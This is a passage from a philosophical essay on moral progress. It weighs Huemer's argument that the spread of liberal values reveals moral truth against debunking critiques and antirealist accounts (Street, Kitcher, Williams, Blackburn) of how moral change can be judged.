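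The retreat of democracy looks larger by population than by number of countries. Our World in Data reports that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. Most of that fall comes from India, whose 1.4 billion people V-Dem no longer counts as living in a democracy. But 87 of 179 countries, or 49 per cent, are still democracies. That is close to the half that Huemer reported, although he used a different dataset and threshold. So the forecast was wrong, but democracy has still spread since 1800.

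People can also lose democratic institutions without ceasing to believe in democracy. El Periódico notes that Belarus, Russia and Rwanda still hold elections, though everyone knows the result beforehand. A king in 1700 would not have felt the need to hold them. But Huemer uses the spread of democracy as evidence of what people believe, so he cannot ignore its decline. Another of his trends, the decline of torture, also faces contrary evidence. Realtid's *Sverige näst bäst på demokrati* reports that V-Dem found torture getting much worse in 33 countries.

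A realist can blame such setbacks on bias. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that a few setbacks would not refute Huemer, but he thinks the trend is weaker than Huemer suggests and partly reflects a Western choice of examples. He also complains that blaming bias explains little about episodes such as Nazi Germany. If every liberal change counts as insight and every illiberal one as bias, no possible history could count against Huemer's theory. To avoid this, Huemer would need a way to tell when people have become more biased without relying on whether they have become less liberal.

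### How many independent cases are there?

Huemer argues that the trend toward liberal values is too regular to be an accident. His argument depends on how many societies changed independently, and Hopster thinks that few did. Suppose that each society is as likely to become less liberal as more liberal. The chance that ten societies all become more liberal is 1 in 1,024 if they change independently, but 1 in 2 if nine of them copy the first.

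The changes on different issues influenced one another. Slavery in modern times was usually racist, so opposition to slavery was connected with opposition to racism. The American movements for racial equality and women's equality both appealed to rights and influenced each other. The end of empires helped democracy to spread. These connections help to explain why the changes all went in the same direction, but not why that direction was liberal.

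Countries also influenced one another. The American Revolution set an example for the French, and India's independence movement inspired others. In 1948 the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which its members had negotiated after many of them had seen the same horrors in the Second World War. Hopster argues that since people often adopt the values of those around them, we should expect centuries of growing contact to have brought countries' values closer together.

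Even countries that never copied each other may have become more liberal for the same reasons. Many of them became richer, healthier, better educated and more industrial at around the same time. Hopster thinks moral norms often help people cooperate, so similar societies with similar problems will tend to adopt similar norms.

It is hard to find a society that became liberal without outside influence and under different conditions from the rest. The clearest case of independent convergence is an illiberal one. After people took up farming, steep hierarchies developed in both Eurasia and the Americas, thousands of years before the two had regular contact. Someone who compared the Aztec and Ottoman empires in 1500 could have used Huemer's reasoning to conclude that people everywhere were discovering that hierarchy is right. Huemer would presumably reply that hierarchical societies had conquered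 the others. That is a good reply, but it means that even independent convergence isn't evidence of truth until we have ruled out such explanations.

A copied belief can still be evidence. Japanese doctors learned the germ theory of disease from Europeans, but their agreement was still evidence for it because they could test the theory and reject it. Whether the spread of liberal values is evidence depends on why people copied them. If a government banned the slave trade because of British warships, its ban is no evidence that slavery is wrong. Indians who demanded self-government were resisting British power, so British pressure does not explain their demand, although they stood to gain from self-government.

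If countries mostly take their values from powerful neighbours, their values should become less liberal when those neighbours' values do. Recent events give this some support. El Periódico reports that the second index attributes the decline of democracy to repeated crises and the growing influence of autocratic powers. If that is right, the process that spread liberal values can also spread illiberal ones.

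### Self-interest and empathy

Copying explains how liberal values spread, but not why anyone first wanted them. Cofnas thinks they appeal to most people in any society because most people are not its rulers. When ordinary people gain political power, they tend to use it to protect themselves from being pushed around. On his account, they can do this without having discovered any moral truth.

If liberal values spread mainly because of self-interest, people should accept equality within their own society more readily than equality with foreigners, and they do. The United States spends less than 1 per cent of its federal budget on foreign aid. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters that Cofnas cites, 57 per cent thought the country spent too much on aid and 6 per cent thought it spent too little. If people had come to see that everyone matters equally, it would be strange for them to apply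 this only to their fellow citizens. Huemer could reply that reformers have not yet extended equality to foreigners, just as Locke did not extend toleration to atheists.

Cofnas argues that revolutions show the same limits. American revolutionaries declared that all men were created equal while many of them owned slaves. In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett heard a public reading of the Massachusetts constitution, which said that all men were born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. In France, Olympe de Gouges published a declaration of the rights of women two years after the revolutionaries had declared the rights of man, and the revolutionary government later banned women's clubs. Cofnas asks why, if the revolutionaries recognised a truth about equality, they did not apply it to slaves and women. Self-interest explains why they left these people out and why those people objected.

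Hopster also argues that if moral truths were like difficult theorems, we would expect small groups of experts to find them, but most campaigners for reform were people demanding what they thought they were owed. Clarkson and the Quakers who campaigned against the slave trade were exceptions, since they were not asking for anything for themselves.

Cofnas also thinks that much of the decline in violence did not result from a change in moral beliefs. The American murder rate fell by about half between the 1990s and 2019, and nobody thinks this was because Americans had become more opposed to murder. In one comparison of pre-Columbian skeletons from the Americas, signs of violent injury appeared in 13.4 per cent of hunter-gatherers and 2.7 per cent of people from Inca, Aztec and Maya cities. Both groups probably disliked being attacked, but states could do more to prevent it. A man in New Guinea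 said that after the Australian government arrived, he could eat without looking over his shoulder.

Safety then changes people's feelings. People who seldom see violence find it more shocking, and people who are less afraid of strangers sympathise with them more easily. Cofnas uses this to explain why European governments moved from burning criminals in public to hanging them in public, then to hanging them in private, and in many countries to abolishing executions. He argues that empathy does not track moral truth either, because it evolved to help our ancestors raise their young and cooperate. That argument fails if the suffering that arouses empathy is what makes cruelty wrong, as many naturalist realists would say. But self-interest and fear of violence explain much of the trend even without the argument about empathy.

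Cofnas concludes only that the spread of liberal values does not by itself support either realism or antirealism. A standard formula of probability theory shows why:

P(realism | spread) / P(antirealism | spread) = [P(realism) / P(antirealism)] × [P(spread | realism) / P(spread | antirealism)]

Here P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. The formula implies that evidence changes the odds between two theories only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If liberal values had an 80 per cent chance of spreading under realism and a 20 per cent chance under antirealism, their spread would multiply the odds of realism over antirealism by four. If the chance were 80 per cent under both, the odds would stay the same. Nobody can measure these chances, but Hopster and Cofnas have given reasons to put the figure for antirealism well above what Huemer assumed.

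### Could morality consist in enlightened self-interest?

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, thinks that Cofnas defeats Huemer's argument for non-naturalism but does not refute Enlightened Self-Interest Realism, which Arvan defends. On this view, moral truths are truths about what people should do to achieve their own ends in the long run, including ends that come from sympathy. If so, people who adopted liberal values out of long-term self-interest were tracking the truth.

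This requires liberal values to serve nearly everyone's interests. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that people who compete for scarce goods do better if they agree on limits, and that they can expect others to agree only to fair ones. Arvan adds that because nobody knows their own future, it is prudent to avoid wronging others and to support rules that are fair to everyone. Even oppressors have a reason to change, because the people they oppress tend to rebel eventually.

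But the rebellion may come too late to matter to a particular oppressor. Suppose a planter died rich and content in 1780, and revolts later ruined his grandchildren. Slavery served his ends all his life, so on Arvan's view it is hard to say why he should have freed his slaves. Arvan admits that some tyrants and slaveholders benefit this way, and says this raises questions about whether moral norms apply to everyone in all circumstances. Most people who condemn slavery think it was wrong for that planter too.

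Arvan also argues that the history can confirm his theory, because theories like his predict both that liberal values will spread and how. If historians found that people adopted these values for the reasons he describes, that would support his account of their motives. But Cofnas expects people to act from much the same motives, and he denies that those motives lead to moral truth. Since both views predict the same behaviour, observing it cannot show which is right. Arvan therefore needs a separate argument that morality consists in enlightened self-interest. Some philosophers would call the resulting view constructivism, because its moral truths depend on what people want.

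### What moral learning should look like

In *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson asks what we should expect to see if people were learning moral truths. He assumes that they learn rationally, adjusting their confidence in a belief to fit the evidence, and derives three predictions.

If Huemer is right, moral beliefs should change fastest when people are gaining the most relevant information. These beliefs have changed far more in recent centuries than in earlier ones, so Huemer needs a reason to think that people in recent centuries have had much more experience or done much more thinking. The spread of printing, mass schooling and cheap travel is a fairly good reason.

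Hanson also expects people to learn from the rest of the world, as doctors do. Moral learning could then explain a change in the world's average opinion, but not why countries still disagree so much. Sweden and Bangladesh, for example, are far apart on homosexuality, abortion and divorce. Hanson adds that Huemer has shown change rather than convergence. If every country became more liberal by the same amount, they would be as far apart as before.

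His last prediction is less obvious. If you are 60 per cent sure of something today and expect to be 70 per cent sure next week, you already have a reason to be 70 per cent sure now. A rational person's best forecast of her future confidence is therefore her present confidence:

E(confidence tomorrow | what she knows today) = confidence today

E is the expected, or average, value. Her confidence will change as she learns more, but she cannot predict whether it will go up or down. Rational learning should therefore look like a random walk, but Huemer describes a steady trend over centuries.

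Huemer can answer that his theory never assumed people were fully rational. If people are biased and can depart only slightly from the views around them, their beliefs may approach the truth slowly, over centuries. This answer saves the theory, but it makes moral learning harder to distinguish from any other slow process that pushes values in one direction.

Hanson thinks the process is economic growth. National values vary along a dimension that closely follows average wealth, and when a country suddenly becomes richer, its score on that dimension suddenly rises. He says this accounts for many of the changes Huemer describes. Richer individuals do not differ from their poorer compatriots in the same way, which fits the finding by Alexander and colleagues that shared opportunities influence values more than private advantages do. Hanson argues that if we need wealth to explain much of the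 variation anyway, we may as well use it to explain the rest.

That last step goes too far. Realtid reports that the United States, one of the world's richest countries, lost 24 per cent of its score on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy in a single year, so wealth cannot be the only influence. Nor does a belief's dependence on wealth show that it fails to track the truth. Rich societies can afford more telescopes, but that doesn't discredit astronomy. Wealth also pays for schools, newspapers and travel, through which people learn how others live. To debunk liberal values, Hanson would have to show that wealth changed people's values without giving them better reasons.

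### The contingentist dilemma

Huemer's opponents do not have to deny that liberal values are better than the ones they replaced, and the contingentist dilemma takes this for granted. In full, it runs:

1. Contingent influences, such as culture and psychology, do a great deal to shape our moral attitudes.
2. Either those influences are connected with the moral facts that non-naturalists believe in, or they are not.
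3. If they are not, our attitudes have almost certainly missed those facts.
4. If they are, the influences tend to give us knowledge of the facts, but no good explanation of moral progress is likely to include such a connection.
5. So we do not know those facts.
6. If we do not know them, non-naturalism is false.

The fourth step rests on comparing Huemer's explanation with ones a social scientist might offer, such as that trade makes countries more peaceful. The trade explanation is more parsimonious than Huemer's, because it does not need facts that cause nothing or a special ability to grasp them. It is easier to test, because historians can check whether peace tends to follow trade. They will find awkward cases such as 1914, when Britain and Germany went to war despite being important trading partners. The trade explanation is also more fruitful, because it raises further questions, such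 as which kinds of trade have this effect and how long it takes.

Huemer's theory does worse on all three counts. It does not predict which moral truth people will grasp next, or where, or when. It also gives no way to tell a reformer who has grasped a truth from one who is sincerely mistaken, since both will feel that they have grasped one. In its favour, it explains moral and scientific progress in the same way, and it uses assumptions that many realists already held for other reasons.

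Other non-naturalists can accept the trade explanation and add a moral principle to it, but Huemer can't, because he offered moral truth as the best explanation of why people's beliefs changed. He therefore has to show that it explains the change better than trade, wealth and self-interest do.

Even if the dilemma succeeds, it doesn't rule out naturalist realism, constructivism, or the kinds of expressivism that allow for moral truth. It also doesn't support error theory, because it assumes that some moral beliefs are better than others. Error theorists deny this, so they would reject the argument at the outset, along with Huemer's.

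The final step holds only if non-naturalism includes the claim that we know some moral facts, as most non-naturalists think it does. Someone could drop that claim and still believe that moral facts exist, but they could no longer say that people discovered that slavery is wrong.

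## Can debunking show that newer moral beliefs are better?

When Burr killed Hamilton, many American gentlemen believed that honour required them to answer an insult with a duel. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen traced such codes of honour to herding societies, where animals are easy to steal and the law is weak. A herdsman with a reputation for revenge loses fewer animals, so the code could have spread whether or not anyone had a duty to fight.

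A believer in moral progress can put this kind of explanation to use. Huemer tried to show that truth drew people towards liberal beliefs. A selective debunking argument instead discredits the beliefs people gave up and spares the ones that replaced them:

1. Older beliefs, such as loyalty to the tribe, disgust at outsiders and the duty to avenge insults, came from off-track processes.
2. The newer beliefs did not.
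3. So when people exchanged the older beliefs for the newer ones, their moral beliefs became better justified.

A process that doesn't track the truth can still produce a true belief by luck, so debunking an older moral belief doesn't show that it was false. People often draw the stronger conclusion that the change in belief removed an error, but that requires a further argument.

The second premise is harder to defend. Where there are police and courts, a man who shoots someone for insulting him loses more than he gains. That may be why most people now think it is wrong to fight over an insult, but this reason has no more to do with moral truth than the herdsman's reasons did. If the herdsman's belief is discredited because it was useful, ours is discredited for the same reason. A selective debunker therefore has to find some difference between the sources of the older and newer beliefs.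 Peter Singer thinks the difference is that the newer beliefs come from reason.

### Singer and the footbridge

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, starts with a story that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told his research subjects. A brother and sister on holiday have sex once, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say at once that this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, remember the contraception, look for another reason, and often end by saying that they just know it is wrong. Singer concludes that an intuition produced the judgement and the reasons came later.

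He then discusses two dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say you should throw the switch. In the second, you are on a footbridge and can save the five only by pushing a very large stranger in front of the trolley. Most people say you should not push him, although one person dies to save five in both cases.

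Philosophers have looked for a principle that would justify treating the cases differently. One suggestion is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means. But suppose the switch sends the trolley round a loop, where the large stranger's body will stop it before it reaches the five. Throwing the switch then uses him as a means too, yet most people think it would be right.

Singer thinks no such principle exists. For most of our evolutionary history, people could kill each other only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, and our ancestors evolved a strong emotional reaction against doing so. Killing by throwing a railway switch has been possible for only a century or two, so it doesn't trigger that reaction. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally how long a way of killing has been available. He would therefore discount the reaction against pushing and keep the judgement that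 one death is a lesser tragedy than five, which he thinks comes from reason.

### How well have the experiments held up?

Singer relied on brain scans that Joshua Greene and four colleagues published in 2001. In each of two experiments, nine participants judged 60 dilemmas while lying in a scanner. As Greene expected, "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion than "impersonal" ones such as the switch. He also expected the few people who approved of pushing to take longer, because they had to overcome their first reaction, and the response times seemed to confirm this.

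The response-time result did not hold up. In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the harmful act. Greene accepted this but argued that other evidence still supported his theory. The effect of physical force on people's judgements has held up better. Bence Bago and colleagues reported in 2022 finding it in every group of cultures they tested, with participants from 45 countries.

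The evidence that reflection leads people to favour saving more lives is weak. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, describe mixed results from studies that compared more and less reflective people. They also cite Rehren's 2022 review of experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection, most of which found no significant effect on moral judgement. After correcting for publication bias, a meta-analysis of the largest group of these experiments found no evidence that reflection made people more favourable to sacrificing one person to save several.

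Approving of the push also doesn't seem to show impartial concern for everyone. In 2015 Kahane and four colleagues reported that people who approved of such sacrifices were no more willing than others to help distant strangers, and were more inclined to egoism.

Better results would not settle the moral question, as Singer acknowledges. A slow judgement is not necessarily truer than a fast one. The philosopher Selim Berker pointed out in 2009 that the argument depends on the claim that physical closeness makes no moral difference. Brain scans cannot show whether that claim is true, and anyone who already accepts it can reject the reaction against pushing without them.

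### Impartial benevolence

In 2012 Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek applied the same strategy to a problem that the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick had left unsolved. Sidgwick found two principles that seemed equally rational but conflicted. Egoism holds that each person should pursue only their own good. Universal benevolence holds that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's.

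Singer and de Lazari-Radek proposed trusting an intuition if it survives careful reflection, if other careful thinkers independently agree with it, and if no off-track process (one that doesn't track the truth) plausibly explains it. They argued that egoism fails the last condition and universal benevolence meets it. Jaquet (2018) explains in *Evolution and utilitarianism* that someone who acted on universal benevolence would sometimes give up vital interests for strangers, so natural selection would not have favoured the belief. Singer and de Lazari-Radek think people grasp it with a general ability to reason, much as they grasp mathematics, and that selection favoured this ability because it was useful for other things.

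The philosopher Roger Crisp objected that evolution would not have favoured egoism either. It would have favoured something like the attitude in the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's joke that he would die for two brothers or eight cousins, but not for one brother. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, replied that looking after yourself normally helps you to reproduce, whereas making sacrifices to help strangers normally does not. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

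Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, has moved some way towards them. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants throw away something valuable for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no special weight to their own good. The first planet's inhabitants seem to him more clearly irrational. But this is a direct argument about what is rational, and it doesn't depend on any knowledge of evolution.

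Even if universal benevolence survives debunking, it is not the belief that spread when people turned against slavery. Most people who condemn slavery still think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Many also believe that individuals have rights that nobody may violate for the general good, which is one reason they would not push the man off the bridge. Singer's argument would discredit the belief in such rights along with tribal loyalty.

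Universal benevolence isn't especially new, either. Singer and de Lazari-Radek cited Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism to show that careful thinkers agree on it. Crisp thinks they exaggerate the agreement, since duties in these traditions often depend on a person's role or on returning favours.

### Does impartiality have a discrediting history too?

Singer and de Lazari-Radek's case for universal benevolence depends on the claim that such benevolence is bad for reproduction. The belief that celibacy is holy is even worse for reproduction, yet it has lasted for many centuries because people teach it to other people's children. Few would conclude that people discovered it through reason. As McKay argued, cultural competition can spread a belief whether or not it is true.

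Culture could have spread impartiality too. Everyone gains when other people are impartial, so everyone has a motive to praise and teach impartiality, whether or not they practise it. A religion that tells its members to care for people of every tribe can recruit from every tribe, and may outgrow one that does not. These suggestions are speculative, but so are many evolutionary explanations of partiality. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, likewise argues that rational benevolence is open to debunking.

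Singer could answer that a cultural explanation of why many people accept the principle does not explain why it seems true to someone who has thought hard about it, but a parent who has thought hard about her special duty to her children could say the same of that duty.

### The trouble with pain

Kahane (2014) raises a more damaging objection in *Evolution and Impartiality*. Universal benevolence requires giving everyone's good equal weight, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. Utilitarians usually add that pleasure is good and pain is bad. If natural selection explains any evaluative belief, it explains the belief that pain is bad, because creatures that enjoyed injury would have left few descendants. So if an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that we should favour our own children, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad.

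Kahane mentions ascetic contemplation and celibate communion with God among the views of a good life that might survive debunking. A utilitarian who kept only those views would have to care equally about everyone but would have no reason to relieve anyone's pain. The argument would also remove much of the case against slavery, because the pain of a whipping would no longer count against the practice.

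Singer and de Lazari-Radek had replied in advance that if every theory of well-being has a debunking explanation, none of them is worse off. Kahane compares this to cult members disagreeing about why their leader is great. If they learn that they admire him only because somebody brainwashed them, they should not go back to arguing about which of his qualities is the greatest.

In 2014 Singer and de Lazari-Radek offered a better reply. They argued that pain already makes us want to avoid it, so our ancestors gained nothing by also believing that it is bad, and selection would not have favoured the belief. Jaquet objects that the belief could still be a by-product of the dislike of pain that selection gave us. Bramble sides with Singer and disputes Kahane's claim that beliefs about pleasure and pain are easy to debunk.

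Kahane argues that feeling pain tells us what pain is like, but that we need a further judgement to conclude that it is bad.

Jaquet suggests that utilitarians could treat moral truths as independent of our attitudes, but what is good for a person as dependent on what that person likes and wants. Our evolved dislike of pain would then make pain bad for us, regardless of how we came to have it. This protects the belief that pain is bad from debunking. But someone who favours her own family can ask why her duties shouldn't also depend on her attitudes, and the theory of evolution doesn't settle that question.

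### Prohibitions with no good reason behind them

Kahane's objection succeeds because natural selection influenced nearly all our values, including the ones Singer wants to keep. Selective debunking works better when it relies on a fault that only some beliefs have. Buchanan and Powell count it as progress when people stop condemning something that was never wrong, a change they call "proper de-moralization". The end of bans on interracial marriage is a plausible example.

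A groundless prohibition can create evidence that seems to support it. Buchanan and Powell describe societies that deny women or black people all but the most basic education and give them only menial work. Few of them then get a chance to show what they can do. Everyone else sees them doing simple jobs and concludes that they are capable of nothing more, which seems to justify denying them further education.

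Buchanan and Powell also take up Anderson's point about power, and illustrate it with a letter, taken from Tocqueville, that an aristocratic Frenchwoman wrote to her daughter before the Revolution. She writes as a fond grandmother, then mentions that the leader of a nearby tax protest was broken on the wheel and thirteen others were hanged, which she thinks sets a good example to the rest.

A prohibition can last even if nobody gains from it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in a 1992 model that almost any rule can become stable if people punish those who break it and those who fail to punish. People then obey and enforce the rule to avoid punishment, and a child who grows up among them may never meet anyone who questions it.

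These explanations don't undermine the belief that pain is bad. They also allow a test that doesn't depend on people's moral views. If a country admits women to its universities and they pass the examinations, people learn that the old belief about women's abilities was false.

Dropping a prohibition is also easier to justify than adopting one. Someone who forbids a marriage owes the couple a reason, and if that reason fails, the couple can ask to be left alone without proving any new moral principle. But the belief that slavery is wrong supports a prohibition. Discrediting the excuses for slavery helps support that belief only if people already accept that nobody may treat others this way without a very good excuse.

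Buchanan and Powell warn that people can also be wrong to drop a rule. They consider the old rule against unmarried women having children. In an unjust society that gives poor mothers little support, they say, keeping the rule could perhaps be better on the whole. A rule may protect people even when its defenders give bad reasons for it.

### Did people reason their way to the newer beliefs?

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar think people often improve their moral beliefs by trying to treat like cases alike. They call this consistency reasoning. A person judges two cases differently, finds no morally relevant difference between them, and revises the judgement she is less sure of.

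For example, a woman who would never keep a dog in a crate too small to turn round in learns that some farmers keep pigs that way. She cannot think of a difference between dogs and pigs that would justify this, so she starts to object to how pigs are treated. Kumar and Campbell argue that when people learn more about others and how they are treated, reasoning like this tends to make their concern wider and more equal.

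However, consistency does not determine which judgement a person should revise. In the 1850s the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh argued that slaves were better off than free factory workers, whose employers owed them nothing once they were old or sick. He concluded that slavery would suit white workers as well as black people. This removed an inconsistency, but in a way that would have taken freedom away from more people. Kumar and Campbell could fairly reply that Fitzhugh was wrong about how slaves lived. But Singer's argument about the footbridge also uses consistency to remove a protection, in this case the stranger's, and it involves no factual mistake.

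Rehren and Blunden examine the evidence on whether moral reasoning causes moral progress and find that it supports neither answer. They focus on reasoning as a direct cause, where large numbers of people reason their way to better beliefs. Reasoning could also work indirectly, if a few people reason and the rest follow them for other reasons, such as conformity or respect for authority.

Kumar and Campbell's experimental evidence comes from three papers on trolley dilemmas. In one, people judged a case like the switch more harshly after reading a case like the footbridge, which might mean they were trying to be consistent. But the average difference was half a point on a seven-point scale, and psychologists have other explanations for it. Rehren and Blunden point out that this is a very small change compared with deciding that slavery is unjust. Small changes could add up if people reasoned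 often and the effects lasted, but they know of no study that has measured either.

The historical evidence has different problems. Kumar and Campbell show that people gained access to better information at about the time that moral beliefs improved. Rehren and Blunden reply that people can have access to information without learning it. For example, the internet has made scientific information far easier to find, but average scientific knowledge has hardly changed in three decades. A historian would also have to show that the people who learned the facts were the same people who changed their moral views, that they learned the facts first, and that nothing else, such as education or growing wealth, caused both.

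Even then, reasoning might not be the link. People who meet members of another group tend to become less prejudiced, but research suggests this is mainly because they become less anxious and more sympathetic, and less because they learn about the group.

This criticism leaves the second premise of the selective argument with little support, at least if the premise means that most people reached the newer beliefs by reasoning. It does not show that the newer beliefs came from an off-track process, since naturalist realists can still say that sympathy led people to the truth. Debunkers who explain the same changes by self-interest or wealth have to meet the same standards of evidence, and they also lack records of what changed individual minds in the eighteenth century.

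The evidence is better for some of the few people who led the way. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He entered to win the prize, but what he read about the slave trade for the essay convinced him that somebody had to end it. Nobody recorded how many of those who later signed petitions had weighed such evidence themselves, and how many signed because their neighbours did.

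## Without independent moral truths, is moral change arbitrary?

If no moral truths hold independently of what people value, the abolitionists did not discover one that the planters had missed. It is then no objection to the change that its causes had no tendency to lead people to an independent truth. The change could still be arbitrary in the other two senses, since opposition to slavery might have spread by accident and without anyone weighing reasons. If nothing more can be said for the change, giving up slavery was no better than a change in fashion.

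Queloz and Cueni think Nietzsche shows how to resist this conclusion. They describe three stages of atheism. At the first, people stop believing in God but largely keep Christian morality. At the second, they notice that this morality was supposed to get its authority from God and conclude that nothing has any value. At the third, they ask why a value should need that kind of authority. Someone who gives up moral realism and decides that all moral change is arbitrary is still at the second stage. To move past it, she needs another way to tell good changes from bad ones.

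### What follows from your own values

Street's constructivism offers one way to judge a moral change. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), she holds that a judgement about what you have reason to do is true if it follows from your practical point of view, meaning the other things you value together with the non-moral facts. Schwartz and Velasco describe her example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Ann is mistaken, because what she values gives her a reason to buy one.

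Other constructivists define moral truths as the results of a procedure, such as an agreement among people who don't know what position they will have in society. Street finds this definition inadequate and treats the procedure as only an aid to working out what follows from a point of view.

On her account, a change of moral belief is an improvement for someone if the new belief follows better from her values than the old one did. Suppose an English merchant condemns kidnapping but invests in the slave trade because he wrongly believes the captives are prisoners of war. Once he learns that traders kidnap them, his own values count against his investment, whether he got those values from natural selection, his mother or the Church.

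The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a harder case, a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants above all to torture people and has made no mistake about the facts or about what his values imply. On Street's account, he has good reason to torture. Kantian constructivists such as Korsgaard deny that such a person is possible. They argue that someone who treats his own aims as worth pursuing must think he has worth as a person who sets aims, and that other people have the same worth for the same reason. Street rejects this argument because Caligula can care about his aims simply because they are his. She accepts that he is possible, but she thinks human beings share enough of their nature and circumstances to have many of the same reasons. On her account, the rest of us also have excellent reasons, given our values, to lock him up.

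This conclusion is easier to accept about an imaginary monster than about a planter, who may take no pleasure in cruelty and simply care about his family, his income and his neighbours' good opinion, but not about his slaves. On Street's account, if his values were coherent, abolition was an improvement for the slaves but not for him, and the account provides no further basis for judging whether their society improved. Sauer points out in *Moral Teleology* that a whole society does not have a set of motives as a person does. Maclure, who defends a version of Street's view, thinks it needs an account of how people developed morality together over history. Such an account might explain why a planter's grandson came to care about people his grandfather ignored, but it would not determine whose values should count while the two sides still disagreed.

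### Repairing failures of altruism

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher offers a test of whether a society's morality has improved. He starts with ancestors who lived in small groups, much as chimpanzees do, and who cared about one another enough to live together but not enough to do so peacefully. One would ignore what another wanted, a fight would follow, and the group would spend a long time making peace. Kitcher calls such cases altruism failures. Rules made them less common, because people could follow a rule even when their sympathy ran out. Kitcher thinks that morality is a social tool for remedying altruism failures and that it improves when it does this better. A tool can improve without getting closer to any truth. Sauer's example is the wheel, which has improved greatly since prehistory.

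One of Kitcher's examples is an old law of revenge. If a man raped someone's daughter, her father could rape the rapist's daughter in return. Later laws punished only the rapist. The old law answered one altruism failure with another, because it ignored everything the rapist's daughter wanted. The change was therefore progress by Kitcher's test, and abolition also counts as progress for a similar reason.

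However, a rule can perform a function unjustly. The philosopher Catherine Wilson objects that a society can hold together well by giving everyone a fixed role, as a caste system does. Sauer replies that flexible roles became more useful as people began to live in larger groups. This may be true in general, but plantation slavery fixed people's roles for life and flourished within a large commercial empire.

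Buchanan and Powell object that infants, severely disabled people and animals cannot return cooperation or make trouble if others ignore them, so a morality whose function is to secure cooperation would give people no reason to protect them. Sauer answers that infants and disabled people have relatives who love them and will campaign for them, but this answer does not cover animals such as pigs.

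Much depends on how Kitcher describes morality's function. If the function is to prevent conflict, a plantation with enough armed overseers performs it well. Kitcher can reply that conflict is only a symptom of altruism failures, and that the slaves' wishes go unmet even when nobody dares to complain. This reply gives the right verdict on the plantation only if a slave's wishes matter as much as an owner's, which the planter denies. The fact that morality began as a remedy for altruism failures also doesn't imply that the planter has to use it as one.

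### Knowing what a value is for

Bernard Williams asked what purpose a single value serves, rather than morality as a whole. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he imagined a simple community whose members need information from one another. Suppose a woman in a tree can see a lion that the people below cannot. They depend on her to look carefully and tell them what she saw, so the community needs its members to be accurate and sincere. But if she valued sincerity only as a means to her own ends, she would lie whenever lying served those ends better, and nobody could rely on her. Sincerity therefore serves its purpose only if people also value it for its own sake.

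A vindicatory genealogy is an account of origins that gives us reason to keep what it explains. Williams's story is one, because someone who learns it gains a reason to keep valuing honesty and no reason to value it less.

Queloz, who also judges ideas by the purposes they serve, points out that scientists knowingly use idealisations that match nothing in the world and don't value them any less for that. An antirealist could say something similar about human rights. Even if rights exist only because people recognise them, the right not to be owned protects people from being at someone else's mercy. Anyone who might end up in that position, or who cares about people who might, has a reason to keep that right.

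Williams also agreed with Nietzsche that it is a mistake to expect values to come from somewhere beyond luck and social influence. The abolition movement owed its start to a quarrel between Britain and its colonies, but on this view that doesn't count against the movement.

Honesty is an unusually easy case, though, because almost everyone needs reliable information. If a planter learned that the right not to be owned protects people from men like him, he would have no new reason to respect it. This test favours abolition over slavery only if we share the slaves' concerns rather than the planter's.

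### Judging from inside

Street's, Kitcher's and Williams's accounts all need some values to start from, and Simon Blackburn thinks this is no defect. Blackburn is an expressivist, but he argues that expressivists can justify saying what realists ordinarily say, including that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. He calls this view quasi-realism.

Blackburn asks us to imagine a world where everybody, ourselves included, approves of slavery. We judge that world with the values we have now, and we disapprove of it. Saying that slavery would still be wrong there expresses this disapproval, and we don't need an independent moral fact to make sense of it. We can judge moral change in the same way, by looking at what happened to the people involved and using our values to decide whether it was good. Blackburn compares this to the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who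 have to repair their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it.

Street objects that a quasi-realist who talks of independent moral truth must explain, as a realist must, why natural selection would have led us to it. Blackburn replies that evolution led us, for example, to prefer happiness to misery and to sympathise with others, and he thinks both are good. It also gave us worse tendencies, which we can criticise from the standpoint of the better ones. But he sees no standpoint outside all values from which to ask whether all of them might be wrong, and he compares this doubt to the fear that our senses might always deceive us.

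Blackburn's answer sounds like Enoch's assumption that survival is good, and a planter could praise his own upbringing in the same way. Unlike Enoch, though, Blackburn does not have to explain why our beliefs match facts that exist apart from anyone's attitudes, because he does not believe there are such facts. His answer still offers little to someone who cannot decide between the abolitionist's values and the planter's.

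Blackburn also says that Street's argument would defeat her own view, because she too allows that people can be wrong about morality. This objection is less convincing, because the moral truths Street accepts depend on people's values.

### From belief A to belief B

If every test of a moral change starts from somebody's values, the result may depend on whose values we use. Suppose a society moves from belief A to belief B. We can judge the change by the standards of people who held A, the standards of people who hold B, or standards that both groups accept.

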